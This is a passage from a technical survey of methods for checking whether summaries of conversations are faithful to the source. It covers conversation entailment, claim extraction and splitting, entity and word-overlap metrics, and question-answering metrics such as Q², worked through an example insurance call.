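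Speaker labels matter because "I" and "you" refer to different people from one turn to the next. In the insurance call, "The agent has called three times" repeats words from the transcript but attributes them to the wrong person. Short responses can also be ambiguous. If the agent had said "Mm-hm" after the customer's complaint, that could mean "I agree that this is your third call" or only "I'm listening". A summary that says the agent confirmed the earlier calls would be correct only if the agent meant the first.

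Transcribed speech may not show where a sentence ends. One speaker in Zhang and Chai's data says "Margaret Thatcher was prime minister", hesitates, and continues "in India, so many, uh, women are heads of state". The annotators disagreed about whether "in India" ended the first sentence, which would make it a mistake about Thatcher, or began a new point about India.

### Conversation entailment

These examples come from the work that introduced *conversation entailment*, the task of deciding whether a stretch of conversation supports a claim about the people in it. Zhang and Chai took 50 recorded phone conversations from the Switchboard collection, and fifteen volunteers wrote claims about the speakers. Roughly half of the claims were unsupported, and the volunteers had to make these share most of their words with the conversation, so a checker could not succeed by counting shared words.

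On average, five people judged each of the 1,096 claims, and they all agreed on only 53%. The researchers kept the 875 claims on which at least three-quarters of the judges agreed. The dataset therefore leaves out many of the most disputed inferences, so a checker will probably score higher on it than on an unfiltered set of claims.

The claims fall into four types: facts, such as a speaker's job or birthplace; beliefs, including opinions; desires, which are things a speaker wants to happen; and intentions, such as trying to persuade the other speaker or disagree with them.

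One claim about intention is that B suggests that A watch the film *Sleeping with the Enemy*. In the conversation, B asks whether A has seen it, A says no, and B replies, "You have to go see that one." The basic system breaks the conversation and the claim into small grammatical units, such as a verb and its subject, and looks for matches. It finds no match for "suggests" because the word never occurs in the conversation. The fuller system also records, for each utterance, who spoke, which utterance came before, and the *dialogue act*, meaning what the speaker was doing, such as asking a question or giving an opinion. A rule then links "suggests" to B's opinion that A has to see the film.

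On 291 of the claims, the results were as follows, in percent correct:

| System | Facts | Beliefs | Desires | Intentions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built for written text | 58.4 | 52.5 | 51.6 | 33.3 | 53.6 |
| With grammatical features of dialogue | 68.6 | 53.5 | 48.4 | 33.3 | 58.4 |
| With speakers and dialogue acts too | 70.8 | 67.7 | 58.1 | 62.5 | 67.7 |

Adding information about speakers and dialogue acts improved the system's accuracy by 14 points on beliefs and 29 on intentions, but by only about two on facts, which speakers tend to state outright. The gain on intentions comes from about 24 claims, of which the system got 8 right before and 15 after. The test conditions were also favourable, because people had labelled the dialogue acts and the researchers had supplied the correct matches between words. A system that always answered "supported" would have scored 56.4%.

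On the remaining 584 claims, where the system had to match the words itself, Zhang and Chai found a smaller gain, from 53.9% to 58.7%. In a separate comparison with correct matches supplied, information about speakers and dialogue acts again made no difference for facts and the most difference for intentions. The accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest because modern language models process conversations quite differently. The pattern is more useful because it suggests that some claims depend on what people were doing with their words as well as on the words themselves.

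Recording the speaker was not enough, because the 2009 system accepted a relationship if the matched items were close together in its diagram of the conversation, whatever connected them. By that rule, "A suggests that B watch the film" would also pass, since A and B are both close to B's remark. The 2010 version also recorded the kind and direction of each link. With speakers and dialogue acts included, this raised accuracy from 54.8% to the final 58.7%.

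### Sarcasm and tone

If the customer said "It's no bother, I like talking to you people" sarcastically, the remark would strongly support claim C, that the customer was frustrated, rather than rebut it. A transcript usually records the same words either way, so the reader has to judge from the situation. Someone calling for the third time about the same problem is more likely than most to be sarcastic, but the remark may be sincere, since some people enjoy talking on the phone.

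People can disagree severely about such cases. Chun and colleagues (2026), in *CEI*, collected 300 scenarios in which someone speaks indirectly and had three people label the emotional meaning of each. The labelers' agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.06 to 0.25 across five types of indirect speech, not far above chance. The best language model reached 25% accuracy. Because the labelers agreed so little, that score reflects the unreliability of the labels as much as the model's ability.

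A checker can also read too much into a remark. In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) put the same question in different situations and asked models to choose its implied meaning from five options. "Have you done your homework?" is an order to stop playing when a stern father says it to a daughter who is gaming, but an admission of not having done the homework when a panicked student says it to her classmates. On 400 hard items, twelve models scored between 45% and 67%, compared with 88% for people. Arai and Ren chose these items partly because people had disagreed with the meaning GPT-4o wrote the situations to convey, so the gap on ordinary cases is probably smaller.

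The models' mistakes followed a pattern that Arai and Ren describe as giving too much weight to one negative detail. In one item, an older sibling "confidently" asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." A checker that makes the same mistake might approve the claim "The customer was hostile" because the customer said, "This is the third time I've called about it."

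### Later turns

A speaker can withdraw an implied meaning without mentioning it. In a phone call that Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues use, "We're close to the golf course" suggests that the speaker's household plays golf near home. The speaker later withdraws that suggestion by saying, "Unfortunately the house is taking up time." A search for passages about golf would miss this remark because it doesn't mention golf. By contrast, "Sorry, I misread that, it's April" at least signals a correction and gives a new month.

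The researchers gave models an implied statement twice, first without the later remark and then with it. To pass, a model had to accept the statement at first and then consider it less likely. On the real phone calls, people did both in 72% of cases and the best model, a version of Qwen 3, did so in 40%. That model lowered the statement's probability after the remark in 84% of cases, compared with 92% for people. Its main difficulty was therefore drawing the inference in the first place.

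Even the 84% is lenient as a measure of faithfulness checking, because the test counted any drop in score as a success. A model whose score fell from 0.95 to 0.90 would pass, but a checker with a threshold of 0.7 would still approve the claim.

GPT-5.4 kept its original judgement in 96% of cases when the added remark was irrelevant, but it met the test for a change in only 32% of cases, both when the remark weakened the implied statement and when it strengthened it. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues conclude that models maintain beliefs better than they revise them. Their method may exaggerate the difference because they estimated GPT-5.4's probabilities from ten answers per question. If the model answered "true" all ten times at the start, its estimated probability could not rise.

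### Beliefs and goals that nobody stated

Many claims in call summaries and clinical notes concern what a speaker believed or wanted. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, tested how well models infer these beliefs and desires from a transcript. They used six recorded conversations with a total of 1,142 utterances. In each conversation, a "director" with a partly incorrect map gives instructions over an audio link to a "searcher" who moves through a building looking for boxes. After each utterance, three language models recorded any change in what each person believed, wanted or had agreed to do, including what each thought the other believed.

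Two people made the same kind of record from the transcript alone, and two made a reference record with the help of video. Language models then compared each record with the reference. An *unsupported belief* is an entry that the reference neither confirms nor contradicts. Adding up the six conversations gives these totals:

| Record made by | Unsupported beliefs | Per utterance | Contradictions of the reference |
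|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,510 | 1.32 | 931 |
| o3-mini | 645 | 0.56 | 181 |
| Gemma 8.5B | 446 | 0.39 | 813 |
| People without video | 233 | 0.20 | 958 |

The people contradicted the reference about as often as Claude did, which suggests that the transcript often misleads anyone who cannot see the building. But they added far fewer unconfirmed beliefs than the models did.

The comparison between models is weak because each model judged its own record. Claude also judged the human record, so the counts of 1,510 discrepancies in its own record and 233 in the human one at least come from the same judge. But when the researchers checked the first conversation by hand, only 72.5% of the discrepancies Claude reported in its own record and 52.4% of those it reported in the human record were correct.

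A larger problem is that "unsupported" here means missing from the reference record, not unsupported by the conversation. In one case, the director describes a cubicle and then says, in a questioning tone, that there is also a door straight ahead. o3-mini recorded that the director's goal was to confirm features of the environment to navigate accurately. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz count this as an unsupported belief and suggest that the director's "uh" triggered it. But the director probably did want to confirm that the door was there. The annotators had recorded no new goal at that point.

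In another case, the searcher says "yes", and Gemma infers that the searcher knows where a platform and a cubicle are. The reference has no such entry, but the models' instructions included a worked example in which a "yes" leads to several new beliefs about what each person thinks the other believes. Some of the entries counted as unsupported may therefore come from following the instructions, and others may be reasonable inferences that the annotators did not write down.

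## Splitting text into claims and matching names and words

Most checkers first have a language model list the claims in a text, and later steps check only the claims on that list. The model leaves out some statements and splits others into pieces, and both affect inferred claims more than restated facts.

### Which statements make the list

Early extractors kept every statement, including those that could not be checked. FActScore, a 2023 method tested on biographies, breaks a text into short "atomic" facts and reports the share that a source such as Wikipedia supports. A later method, SAFE, reuses its extraction prompt. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) argue in *VERISCORE* that this approach is unfair to answers that mix facts with other material. One answer in their paper compares the pigment betacyanin to a superhero's cape. Extracting that comparison as a fact lowers the answer's score, because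 no search could confirm it.

The VeriScore method extracts only *verifiable* claims, which describe a single event or state with enough detail to identify it. The extraction prompt excludes opinions, advice, personal experiences and hypotheticals, and it gives "would be" as a sign of a hypothetical. In one worked example, a sentence quotes the basketball player Kevin Garnett as saying "you can't get your youth back", adds that he meant it, and speculates that NBA history might have been different if he had played elsewhere. The prompt's example answer keeps only the claim that Garnett said those words, and drops the judgement about his sincerity and the counterfactual.

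The same rule would remove claim C (the customer was frustrated) and claim D (the customer would not have switched without the cover) from the list before they were checked, so a summary that called every customer hostile could still get a perfect score.

Three raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of 360 judgements. They had been asked to pick the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, so the result shows that the filter works as intended, but not how much the discarded statements matter.

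They may matter more in conversation than in reference texts. Song and colleagues gave GPT-4 several kinds of prompts and counted the verifiable claims per sentence in its responses. It averaged 2.31 when continuing passages from non-fiction books, 0.92 when answering prompts that ChatGPT users had shared, and 0.03 when writing stories. *WildClaims* (2025) applies the same claim extractor to chatbot replies in real conversations.

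"Verifiable" here means that a web search could settle the claim. The raters complained that SAFE had extracted "My grandpa assembled a TV", which no search engine can confirm. But if a customer says it on a recorded call, the transcript is enough to confirm that a summary may repeat it. A checker for calls that kept the rule against personal experiences unchanged could remove even "The customer has called three times".

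### Rules for opinions and hypotheticals

*DialFact* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2021) keeps unverifiable statements in its benchmark of 22,245 dialogue replies, which annotators compared with Wikipedia and labelled as supported, refuted or "not enough information". If an annotator marked a reply as non-verifiable because it contained only opinions or personal information, the form automatically chose "not enough information". About 41% of the replies with that label are non-verifiable. So "I haven't been but want to!", said about Ireland, gets the same label as "I heard it's the most popular tourist location in Europe!", even though better evidence might settle the claim about tourism and no encyclopedia could confirm what the speaker wants.

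Annotators often disagreed about which replies were verifiable, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Gupta and colleagues give the example "Guns N' Roses was the greatest rock band of all time", which could be an opinion or a claim about the world. Workers usually chose "not enough information" for such replies whether they read them as opinions or claims, so the final labels don't show the disagreement.

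Practice seems to help annotators agree. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) had three people decide which sentences in chatbot answers contained factual claims. Alpha rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one, after they had discussed their disagreements.

Hypotheticals are more likely to count as verifiable under a prompt that *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) takes from an earlier benchmark. A hypothetical counts if it states its own condition, as does the claim that gold could get cheaper if nobody wanted it for jewelry any more. Speculation about the future with no stated condition does not count. Neither does a claim that uses evaluative words such as "significant", unless it defines them in measurable terms or uses them in an objective context such as economics.

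Claim D states its condition and would probably pass this test, although VeriScore's prompt excludes it. Passing would only add it to the list of claims to check. This test's prompt admits conditionals because a reader can assess their logic and plausibility, which is a weaker standard than support from a particular call. Claim C would probably fail because it doesn't specify how to measure frustration.

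Such a filter can also change what a model writes. Liu and Wang use the prompt while training a model to produce factual answers. If an answer's claims score too low for verifiability, the whole answer receives the penalty score of −1. This training could discourage the model from making any evaluations, including fair ones.

*TriQua* (2026) keeps an opinion when the text attributes it to someone. For example, its prompt turns "Critics described the movie as thrilling" into the fact that critics expressed a positive view. "The customer said the wait was unacceptable" could likewise be kept as a report of a complaint. This rule does not cover Claim C, because the judgement is the summary writer's own.

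### Changes of wording

Extractors also rewrite claims so that each one makes sense alone. In the example from *WildClaims*, "It was released in 2010" needs the name of the product, the first iPad. *Don't Scroll Back* (Min and Song, 2026) lists what a summary of recent messages may have to recover from earlier ones: the person or thing a word refers to, a missing property or state, and a missing causal or logical link. Replacing a pronoun recovers only what the word refers to. If a customer explains a decision forty minutes before announcing it, the extractor must also find the explanation.

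Some rewriting changes how strong a claim is. *CIG* (2026), which measures how much new information each turn adds to a discussion, uses an extractor that removes hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". That suits its purpose, but a faithfulness checker with the same rule would turn "Maybe the customer was frustrated" into claim C and test a stronger statement than the summary's writer made. The extractor also adds implicit claims that a listener would confidently infer, so a checker that used it could test the extractor's inference instead of the writer's.

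Metropolitansky and Larson's extractor, Claimify, marks such additions by putting implied information in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". It also looks for interpretations that a writer has added to a report. In one example, John spoke of the support executives had given him, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". The remark about mentorship may be John's or the writer's. If the context does not settle the question, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including the part that is clear. The same could happen to "The customer mentioned a third call, showing their frustration", which would remove the uncontroversial fact about the third call along with the interpretation.

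### VISTA's categories

*VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker for chatbot replies that keeps unverifiable statements. A language model first lists the claims in a reply, including presuppositions, and uses earlier turns to resolve references. For example, "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" yields the claim that embroidery is a needlework technique and the claim that the speaker didn't know this. The model then compares each claim with a reference text and a running store of claims from earlier turns. It sorts any claim it cannot verify into one of four other categories.

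Three linguistics students used the same labels on 888 claims from 140 conversations:

| Label | Meaning | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The sources support it | 418 |
| Out of scope | An opinion, personal experience or conversational remark | 227 |
| Lacking evidence | Factual, but the sources do not settle it | 213 |
| Abstention | The speaker expresses uncertainty or declines to answer | 22 |
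| Contradicted | The sources refute it | 8 |

The students agreed well, with an alpha of 0.83. About a quarter of the claims were out of scope, which suggests roughly how much a strict filter would remove from this kind of dialogue.

Lewis and colleagues first compared VISTA with other checkers on whole replies, counting a reply as unverifiable if any of its claims was unverifiable. On the FaithDial conversations, with DeepSeek-V3 as the underlying model, VISTA matched the dataset's labels on 81.7% of replies, compared with 63.8% for FActScore and 55.5% for DeepSeek-V3 judging each reply as a whole. On another dataset, AIS, VISTA's accuracy was between 59% and 64% with all eight models tested.

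Besides splitting replies into claims, VISTA had worked examples in its prompts, which the whole-reply judge lacked. Without those examples, its accuracy on FaithDial fell to 70.2%. Removing the dialogue history reduced VISTA's accuracy to 77.2%.

Those comparisons do not test the categories, because the older datasets do not distinguish between kinds of unverifiable content. VISTA with GPT-5 matched the students' labels 92.5% of the time on whether a reply contained anything unverifiable, and 81.5% of the time on the label for each individual claim.

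VISTA's "out of scope" category at least records how many claims went unjudged, which VeriScore's filter does not, but the category is very broad. In the prompt, one example of an out-of-scope claim is "Most people prefer front-loading washing machines because they look more modern", which a survey could test. VISTA is meant for a chatbot's own statements. If someone used it on a call summary, claims about what the customer wanted or felt could also end up out of scope, even though the call contains evidence about both.

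VISTA also adds out-of-scope claims to its store of background knowledge, and the verification prompt accepts that store as evidence. If a chatbot said early on that a user seemed anxious, VISTA could store that remark and later use it to help verify "The user is anxious". However, removing the store left accuracy on FaithDial almost unchanged.

### Losing the link between events

Claim B is that the customer switched so that the daughter could keep seeing Dr. Lee. A splitter may turn it into "The customer switched" and "The daughter could keep seeing Dr. Lee". The customer's request supports the first, and the agent's "Yes, from March" supports the second, at least from March. Both pass without anyone checking whether the customer switched for that reason.

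In symbols, let p be "The customer switched", q be "The daughter could keep seeing Dr. Lee", and R(p, q) be "The customer did p for the sake of q". Claim B asserts

p ∧ q ∧ R(p, q),

and the checker tests only p and q. Some checkers, including one in *CLATTER* (2025), accept a claim when the document entails all its components. That works only if the components together mean the same as the original, and p ∧ q does not entail R(p, q).

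The omission matters little for claim B, which is a reasonable reading of the call. But "The customer switched because it was the third call" also splits into two supported parts, even though its motive is invented. Claim E, that the customer switched because Dr. Lee recommended Plus, would still fail because the recommendation is an event and appears on the list. Splitting therefore catches an invented event but can miss an invented link between real ones.

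Song and colleagues give a similar example, a claim that Chuck Norris's win at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as a leading martial artist. Evidence for the win and for the reputation would not show that the win solidified the reputation. VeriScore often keeps such sentences whole, which makes them hard to verify. When people checked 320 of its claims against search results, 42% were inconclusive, in some cases because no result connected the parts of the claim. One claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, and no search result mentioned both the era and the stuffed tigers.

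Filtering and splitting can together remove every inference from a score. Take the five claims in the call summary, and suppose that an extractor drops C and D, then splits B and E, removing duplicates. Four claims remain: claim A, the two parts of B, and "Dr. Lee recommended Plus". If "The daughter could keep seeing Dr. Lee" counts as a restatement of the agent's answer, the scores are:

| Claims on the list | Checker accepts only restatements | Checker also accepts reasonable inferences |
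|---|---|---|
| All five, unsplit | 1/5 = 0.20 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| C and D removed | 1/3 = 0.33 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| C and D removed, B and E split | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The checkers differ widely on the original claims but agree completely at the end, because by then no reasonable inferences are left. Someone who saw only the final 0.75 might conclude that the summary's inferences had passed a strict test.

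### Keeping the link

A splitter can list the link as a separate claim. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) draws on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, in which the basic facts are properties of individual things and relations between them. The paper's method counts events as things, so a relation between two events can be a claim. For claim B, the list could then include "The purpose of the switch was to keep Dr. Lee".

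The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has the model identify causal, conditional and temporal relationships before it splits the text. *FECT* (2025), which deals with claims about contact-centre calls, checks the relation between words in a separate step.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can reveal an error that a checker misses when it judges the whole sentence. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a claim that expression of the gene APOE4 in neurons increases two substances linked to disease, "causing GABA neuron degeneration". A checker classified the whole sentence as supported, but the benchmark's label was "refuted". After the sentence was split, the checker accepted the claims about the two substances and rejected "APOE4 expression causes GABA degeneration". The split also changed the meaning slightly, since the original sentence can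 mean that the increases cause the damage, rather than the gene's expression directly.

If claim B's purpose is put on a separate line, a human or automated checker still has the original difficulty of deciding whether the call supports that motive. That decision relies on the assumption that people who ask about a doctor and then switch usually want to keep that doctor.

Splitting claims further does not help, and it has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson show that repeatedly splitting a claim about California and New York banning plastic bags can produce "California exists". Their other example is a sentence calling a man named Miller "the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies". If this is shortened to "Miller has been described as an architect", a page about someone who designs buildings could appear to support it.

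Claims can also lose their meaning when a checker separates them. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that mixes facts about two men called Dick Hanley, a football figure and a swimmer. FActScore checks each fact independently and finds support for facts about both men, so it does not detect that the paragraph describes a person who does not exist.

In VISTA, this separation may also hide contradictions between turns. For example, one claim may place the assistant's brother out of town and another in the city. Both could be true if there were two brothers, but the conversation shows there is only one. Lewis and colleagues tested VISTA on 500 dialogues, half of which contained a contradiction. With GPT-5, VISTA found 15% of the contradictions, while GPT-5 reading the whole conversation found 87%. With GPT-4o, the figures were almost equal, at 62% and 64%. Lost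 context may explain only part of the GPT-5 gap, because VISTA also had to split and categorise claims, which is harder than answering a single question.

### Matching names

The simplest way to compare a claim with its context is to look for the same names. *Entity precision* is the share of the named entities in a text that also occur in its source. If E(c) is the set of entities in claim c and E(K) is the set in context K, then

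entity precision = |E(c) ∩ E(K)| / |E(c)|.

*Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026) still reports the measure for summaries of Indian court judgments, and notes that it depends on how well the software recognises names. The name "Plus", for example, is easy to mistake for an ordinary word.

Assuming that the software finds every name, the five claims score as follows:

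| Claim | Entities | Entity precision |
|---|---|---|
| A: Plus covers Dr. Lee from March | Plus, Dr. Lee, March | 3/3 = 1.0 |
| B: Switched to keep Dr. Lee | Dr. Lee | 1/1 = 1.0 |
| C: Was frustrated | None | Undefined |
| D: Would not have switched without cover | None | Undefined |
| E: Switched because Dr. Lee recommended Plus | Dr. Lee, Plus | 2/2 = 1.0 |

Claims B and E both get the maximum score, although the call supports only B. Claims C and D contain no names, so the formula divides zero by zero and the developer has to decide what score to give such claims.

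*Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) follows Nan and colleagues (2021) in distinguishing entity errors from relation errors. A checker can look for relation errors by matching *triples* of subject, relation and object. The call yields triples such as (daughter, sees, Dr. Lee), (Plus, covers, Dr. Lee) and (customer, switches to, Plus). Triple matching catches the invention in claim E because (Dr. Lee, recommended, Plus) is missing. But it also rejects claim B, because that would require something like (customer, wants to keep, Dr. Lee), which is missing too. Entity precision accepts both motives, so neither method separates the reasonable inference from the fabrication.

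### Matching words

Overlap metrics count shared words or phrases instead of names. A simple one computes the share of a claim's words that also occur in the context. "Dr. Lee called about the Plus plan" scores 7/7, or 1.0, because every word is in the call, even though the customer made the call, not the doctor. "The caller asked to change policy" is a fair restatement of "switch me over", but it scores 1/6, or 0.17, because only "the" matches.

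Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, found the same pattern on a large scale. They trained four dialogue systems on each of three collections of conversations and gave them source passages to rely on. Annotators labelled about 12,000 of the resulting replies as fully attributable to the passage, not fully attributable, or generic, like "I don't know about that". Three people judged each reply, with an alpha of 0.7. The benchmark, called BEGIN, then served to test eight kinds of metric:

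- three that count shared words or phrases (BLEU, ROUGE and word-level F1)
- three that use neural networks to compare meaning (BERTScore, BARTScore and BLEURT)
- Q², which generates questions and answers them from the source
- entailment classifiers

Attributable replies had higher median scores than unattributable ones on the six word-overlap and meaning-based metrics, but the ranges overlapped heavily. The researchers then grouped the replies by the length of the passages they copied from the source. On these six metrics and Q², unattributable replies that copied long passages scored higher on average than attributable replies that paraphrased. Among paraphrased replies, only Q² clearly separated attributable from unattributable ones. The entailment classifiers also did better on attributable replies that copied more.

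Most reasonable inferences use words that don't appear in the context, so they resemble the paraphrased replies that score low on these metrics. For example, the word "frustrated" never occurs in the insurance call. A threshold high enough to reject copied errors would probably also reject claim C, whatever the evidence for it.

The metrics did worse on longer sources. They did best on a collection whose source passages average 27 words, the same length as the insurance call. On the other two collections, which average 215 and 271 words, attributable and unattributable replies received nearly identical scores. Real call transcripts are usually much longer. The dialogue systems in the study are old, and better neural metrics may have appeared since, but BLEU, ROUGE and word-level F1 are fixed formulas that still reward copying.

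### Invented names and wrong numbers

Matching is still an easy way to find names and numbers that aren't in the source. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) reports that the most common errors made by summarisers of its time were wrong names, numbers and pronouns. The SpanCopy paper shows a news summary that mentions Hampshire, which the article never mentions. Matching would flag both the drug and the dose in the clinical note that lists 50 mg of amitriptyline.

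One reply in BEGIN claims that Pokémon appeared on television in 1952, that Ringo Starr created it, that George Carlin directed it, and that there were 100 episodes. The source passage mentions Starr and Carlin as narrators of *Thomas the Tank Engine*, and gives Pokémon more than 750 episodes. Matching numbers would catch the wrong episode count, but matching names would miss the unsupported claims about Starr and Carlin, because both names appear in the passage.

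Exact number matching can also reject a supported claim. The transcript supports "The customer has called three times", but it contains "third" and not "three". Numbers can also match by accident. In the George Harrison example, the source gives his birthday, 25 February, but never his age, 25. A number matcher would therefore accept the correct answer without doing the subtraction, and it would also accept the claim that he released 25 albums.

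## Checks that generate and answer questions

A *QA-based metric* tests a claim by means of questions. If the claim is faithful, a question about it should get the same answer from the claim and from the context. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Pick phrases in the claim to serve as expected answers, usually names and noun phrases.
2. Have a model write a question for each phrase.
3. Have another model answer each question from the context.
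4. Compare this answer with the expected one.
5. Average the scores.

A check could turn Claim A, "Plus covers Dr. Lee from March", into the question "When does Plus start covering Dr. Lee?" The expected answer is "March", which matches the answer in the call. If the summary had said May, the mismatch would show which word was wrong.

Most of these metrics use an *extractive* answering model, which can only copy a stretch of the context word for word.

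### How Q² scores a reply

*Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) brought this method from news summaries to dialogue. The metric checks a chatbot's reply against the text it was supposed to rely on, such as a sentence from Wikipedia. In one example, the sentence describes coffee as slightly acidic, but the chatbot says "coffee is very acidic". Q² picks "coffee" as an expected answer and generates the question "What is very acidic?" The answering model finds no answer in the Wikipedia sentence, so the reply scores 0 on that question.

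Q² discards some questions before scoring. It answers each question from the reply itself and keeps the question only if this returns exactly the phrase it started from. To leave out opinions, it also drops questions that have "I" or "you" as the subject or that contain "my" or "your". It then scores the remaining questions by these rules:

| Answer from the context | Score |
|---|---|
| Has the same words as the reply's answer | 1 |
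| Has different words but entails the reply's answer | 1 |
| Contradicts the reply's answer | 0 |
| Neither entails nor contradicts it | Word overlap (F1) |
| Is missing | 0 |

When the words differ, an entailment model compares the answers. Its input includes the question before each answer, which helps it accept "Los Angeles" as support for "LA" when the question is where a band was formed. The F1 score here measures shared words. If the answer from the context is "Friday" and the answer from the reply is "Friday afternoon", they share all the words in the first and half the words in the second, so F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67.

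The reply's score is the average of the scores for its questions. If no question survives the filters, the entailment model compares the whole reply with the source and gives 1 for entailment, 0 for contradiction and 0.5 for neither. No question survived for 6–8% of the replies that the researchers had selected for annotation, but the figure was about 20% for randomly chosen replies, which contain more small talk.

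Q²'s pronoun filter can remove inferences along with opinions. Suppose the insurer's chatbot tells a customer, "You want to keep Dr. Lee, and Plus covers him from March." Q² would drop the question "Who do you want to keep?" and score the reply only on the remaining questions.

### Results on dialogue

To test Q², three of the researchers labelled two chatbots' replies in conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia, the dataset that FaithDial's workers later corrected. They collected 150 consistent and 150 inconsistent replies from each chatbot, then labelled the other chatbot's replies to the same turns, giving 1,088 replies in total. They agreed with a kappa of 0.85 on a sample of 100. They skipped consistent replies that were only small talk, which probably made agreement easier.

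On the 600 selected replies, counting scores above 0.5 as consistent, the results were as follows, in percent:

| Checker | Inconsistent replies caught | Consistent replies passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q² | 86.7 | 67.9 | 77.3 |
| Q² comparing answers by word overlap only | 91.0 | 55.2 | 73.1 |
| Entailment model on the whole reply | 83.7 | 46.8 | 65.3 |

Q² was the most accurate of the three, but it rejected about a third of the consistent replies. Small talk caused some of these errors. One chatbot said, "purple is my favorite color. it's between red and blue." The second sentence was faithful to the source, but Q² generated the question "What is purple?" from the first, with "my favorite color" as the correct answer.

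Q² is better at ranking chatbots than at judging single replies. Honovich and colleagues simulated chatbots in which 5% to 25% of replies were inconsistent, and Q² scores had an average rank correlation of 0.98 with the true order. Even simple word overlap reached 0.88 on this task.

The researchers also tested Q² on Dialogue NLI, a dataset in which the context is an earlier remark or a line describing the speaker. Its accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 67.4% for the entailment model alone. They switched off the pronoun filter for this test because such remarks are mostly about the speaker. Some of the dataset's labels rest on inference. For example, "i'm a manager" is labeled a contradiction of "i'm a doctor" because one person is unlikely to say both, although a doctor can manage a clinic.

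### Related metrics for summaries

*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduced QAGS, the metric for news summaries that Q² builds on. QAGS generates 20 questions per summary, answers each from both the article and the summary, and compares the answers by word overlap. Wang, Cho and Lewis used an extractive model to answer the questions because they assumed that facts appear as stretches of text. QAGS scores correlated with human ratings at 0.55 on one news collection, but at only 0.17 on another whose summaries reword the articles more. The human raters also agreed with each other less on the second collection, which limits how closely any metric can match their ratings.

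*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) added questions generated from the source to test whether the summary covers the source's important points. These questions help measure coverage but not faithfulness. Scores based only on questions from the summary had a correlation of 0.47 with human ratings of consistency, and adding the questions from the source lowered it to between 0.42 and 0.44.

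*QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) changed one component at a time to see which mattered. The best combination, which uses noun phrases as expected answers, reached 77.5% on the validation data. Using only names lowered this to 66.4%, probably because a summary contains only about three names. Changing the answering model made little difference, with results between 75.7% and 77.5%. Removing the rule that gives unanswerable questions a score of 0 lowered the result more, to 72.1%.

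### Claims B and E as questions

The table below shows how these steps could apply to the summary's two claims about the customer's motive, B (to keep Dr. Lee) and E (because he recommended Plus). The answers are illustrative and do not come from running any metric.

| Claim | Question | Expected answer | Possible answer from the call | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Who could keep seeing Dr. Lee? | the daughter | My daughter | 1 |
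| B | Who could the daughter keep seeing? | Dr. Lee | Dr. Lee | 1 |
| B | Why did the customer switch? | so that the daughter could keep seeing Dr. Lee | None | 0 |
| E | Who recommended Plus? | Dr. Lee | Dr. Lee | 1 |
| E | What did Dr. Lee recommend? | Plus | the Plus plan | 1 |

Nobody in the call recommends anything, but a weak answering model may still answer a "who" question with "Dr. Lee" because he is the only person the speakers name. Fabbri and colleagues describe this risk when they explain why unanswerable questions should score 0. If a phrase appears in both texts in different contexts, a model that has to answer may return it, and a false claim then gets full marks. A stricter model would find no answer to either question about the recommendation, so claim E would score 0.

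The customer never gives a reason for switching, so the model has nothing to copy in answer to the "why" question. Claim B therefore averages 2/3, while the invented claim E scores 1. But Q² would probably not generate the "why" question, because the expected answer is not a noun phrase. Claim B would then also score 1, even though no question had tested the customer's motive.

### What the expected answers leave out

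The part of a claim that makes it an inference is rarely in a name or noun phrase. It is "so that" in claim B, the adjective "frustrated" in claim C, and "without" and "would not have" in claim D (that the customer would not have switched without the cover). From claim D, a metric could generate the question "Who would not have switched without that cover?" and get the answer "the customer". The opposite claim, that the customer would have switched even without the cover, leads to almost the same question and could get the same answer.

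This gap affects ordinary errors too. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, found that about 26% of the words annotators marked as wrong in news summaries were outside names and noun phrases. The metrics they studied never use those words as expected answers.

The rest of the claim can still affect the result through the wording of the question. Q² caught the word "very" in the coffee example this way. It also caught a chatbot saying that giant pandas "are reliant on vulnerable species", when the source called the panda a "conservation reliant vulnerable species". The question "What are they reliant on?" returned "conservation". But this depends on how well the answering model accounts for the question's exact wording. If it had answered "coffee" to "What is very acidic?", Q² would have missed the exaggeration.

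Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024) close much of this gap in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* by writing a question for each relation between an event and something connected to it, such as its time, cause or purpose. For claim B, their method could produce the pair "Why did someone switch? So that the daughter could keep seeing Dr. Lee." A person or model then judges whether the source supports the whole pair, so the answer doesn't need to appear as a phrase in the source. But the pair passes only if the source entails it, and the call does not entail claim B.

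### Unanswerable questions

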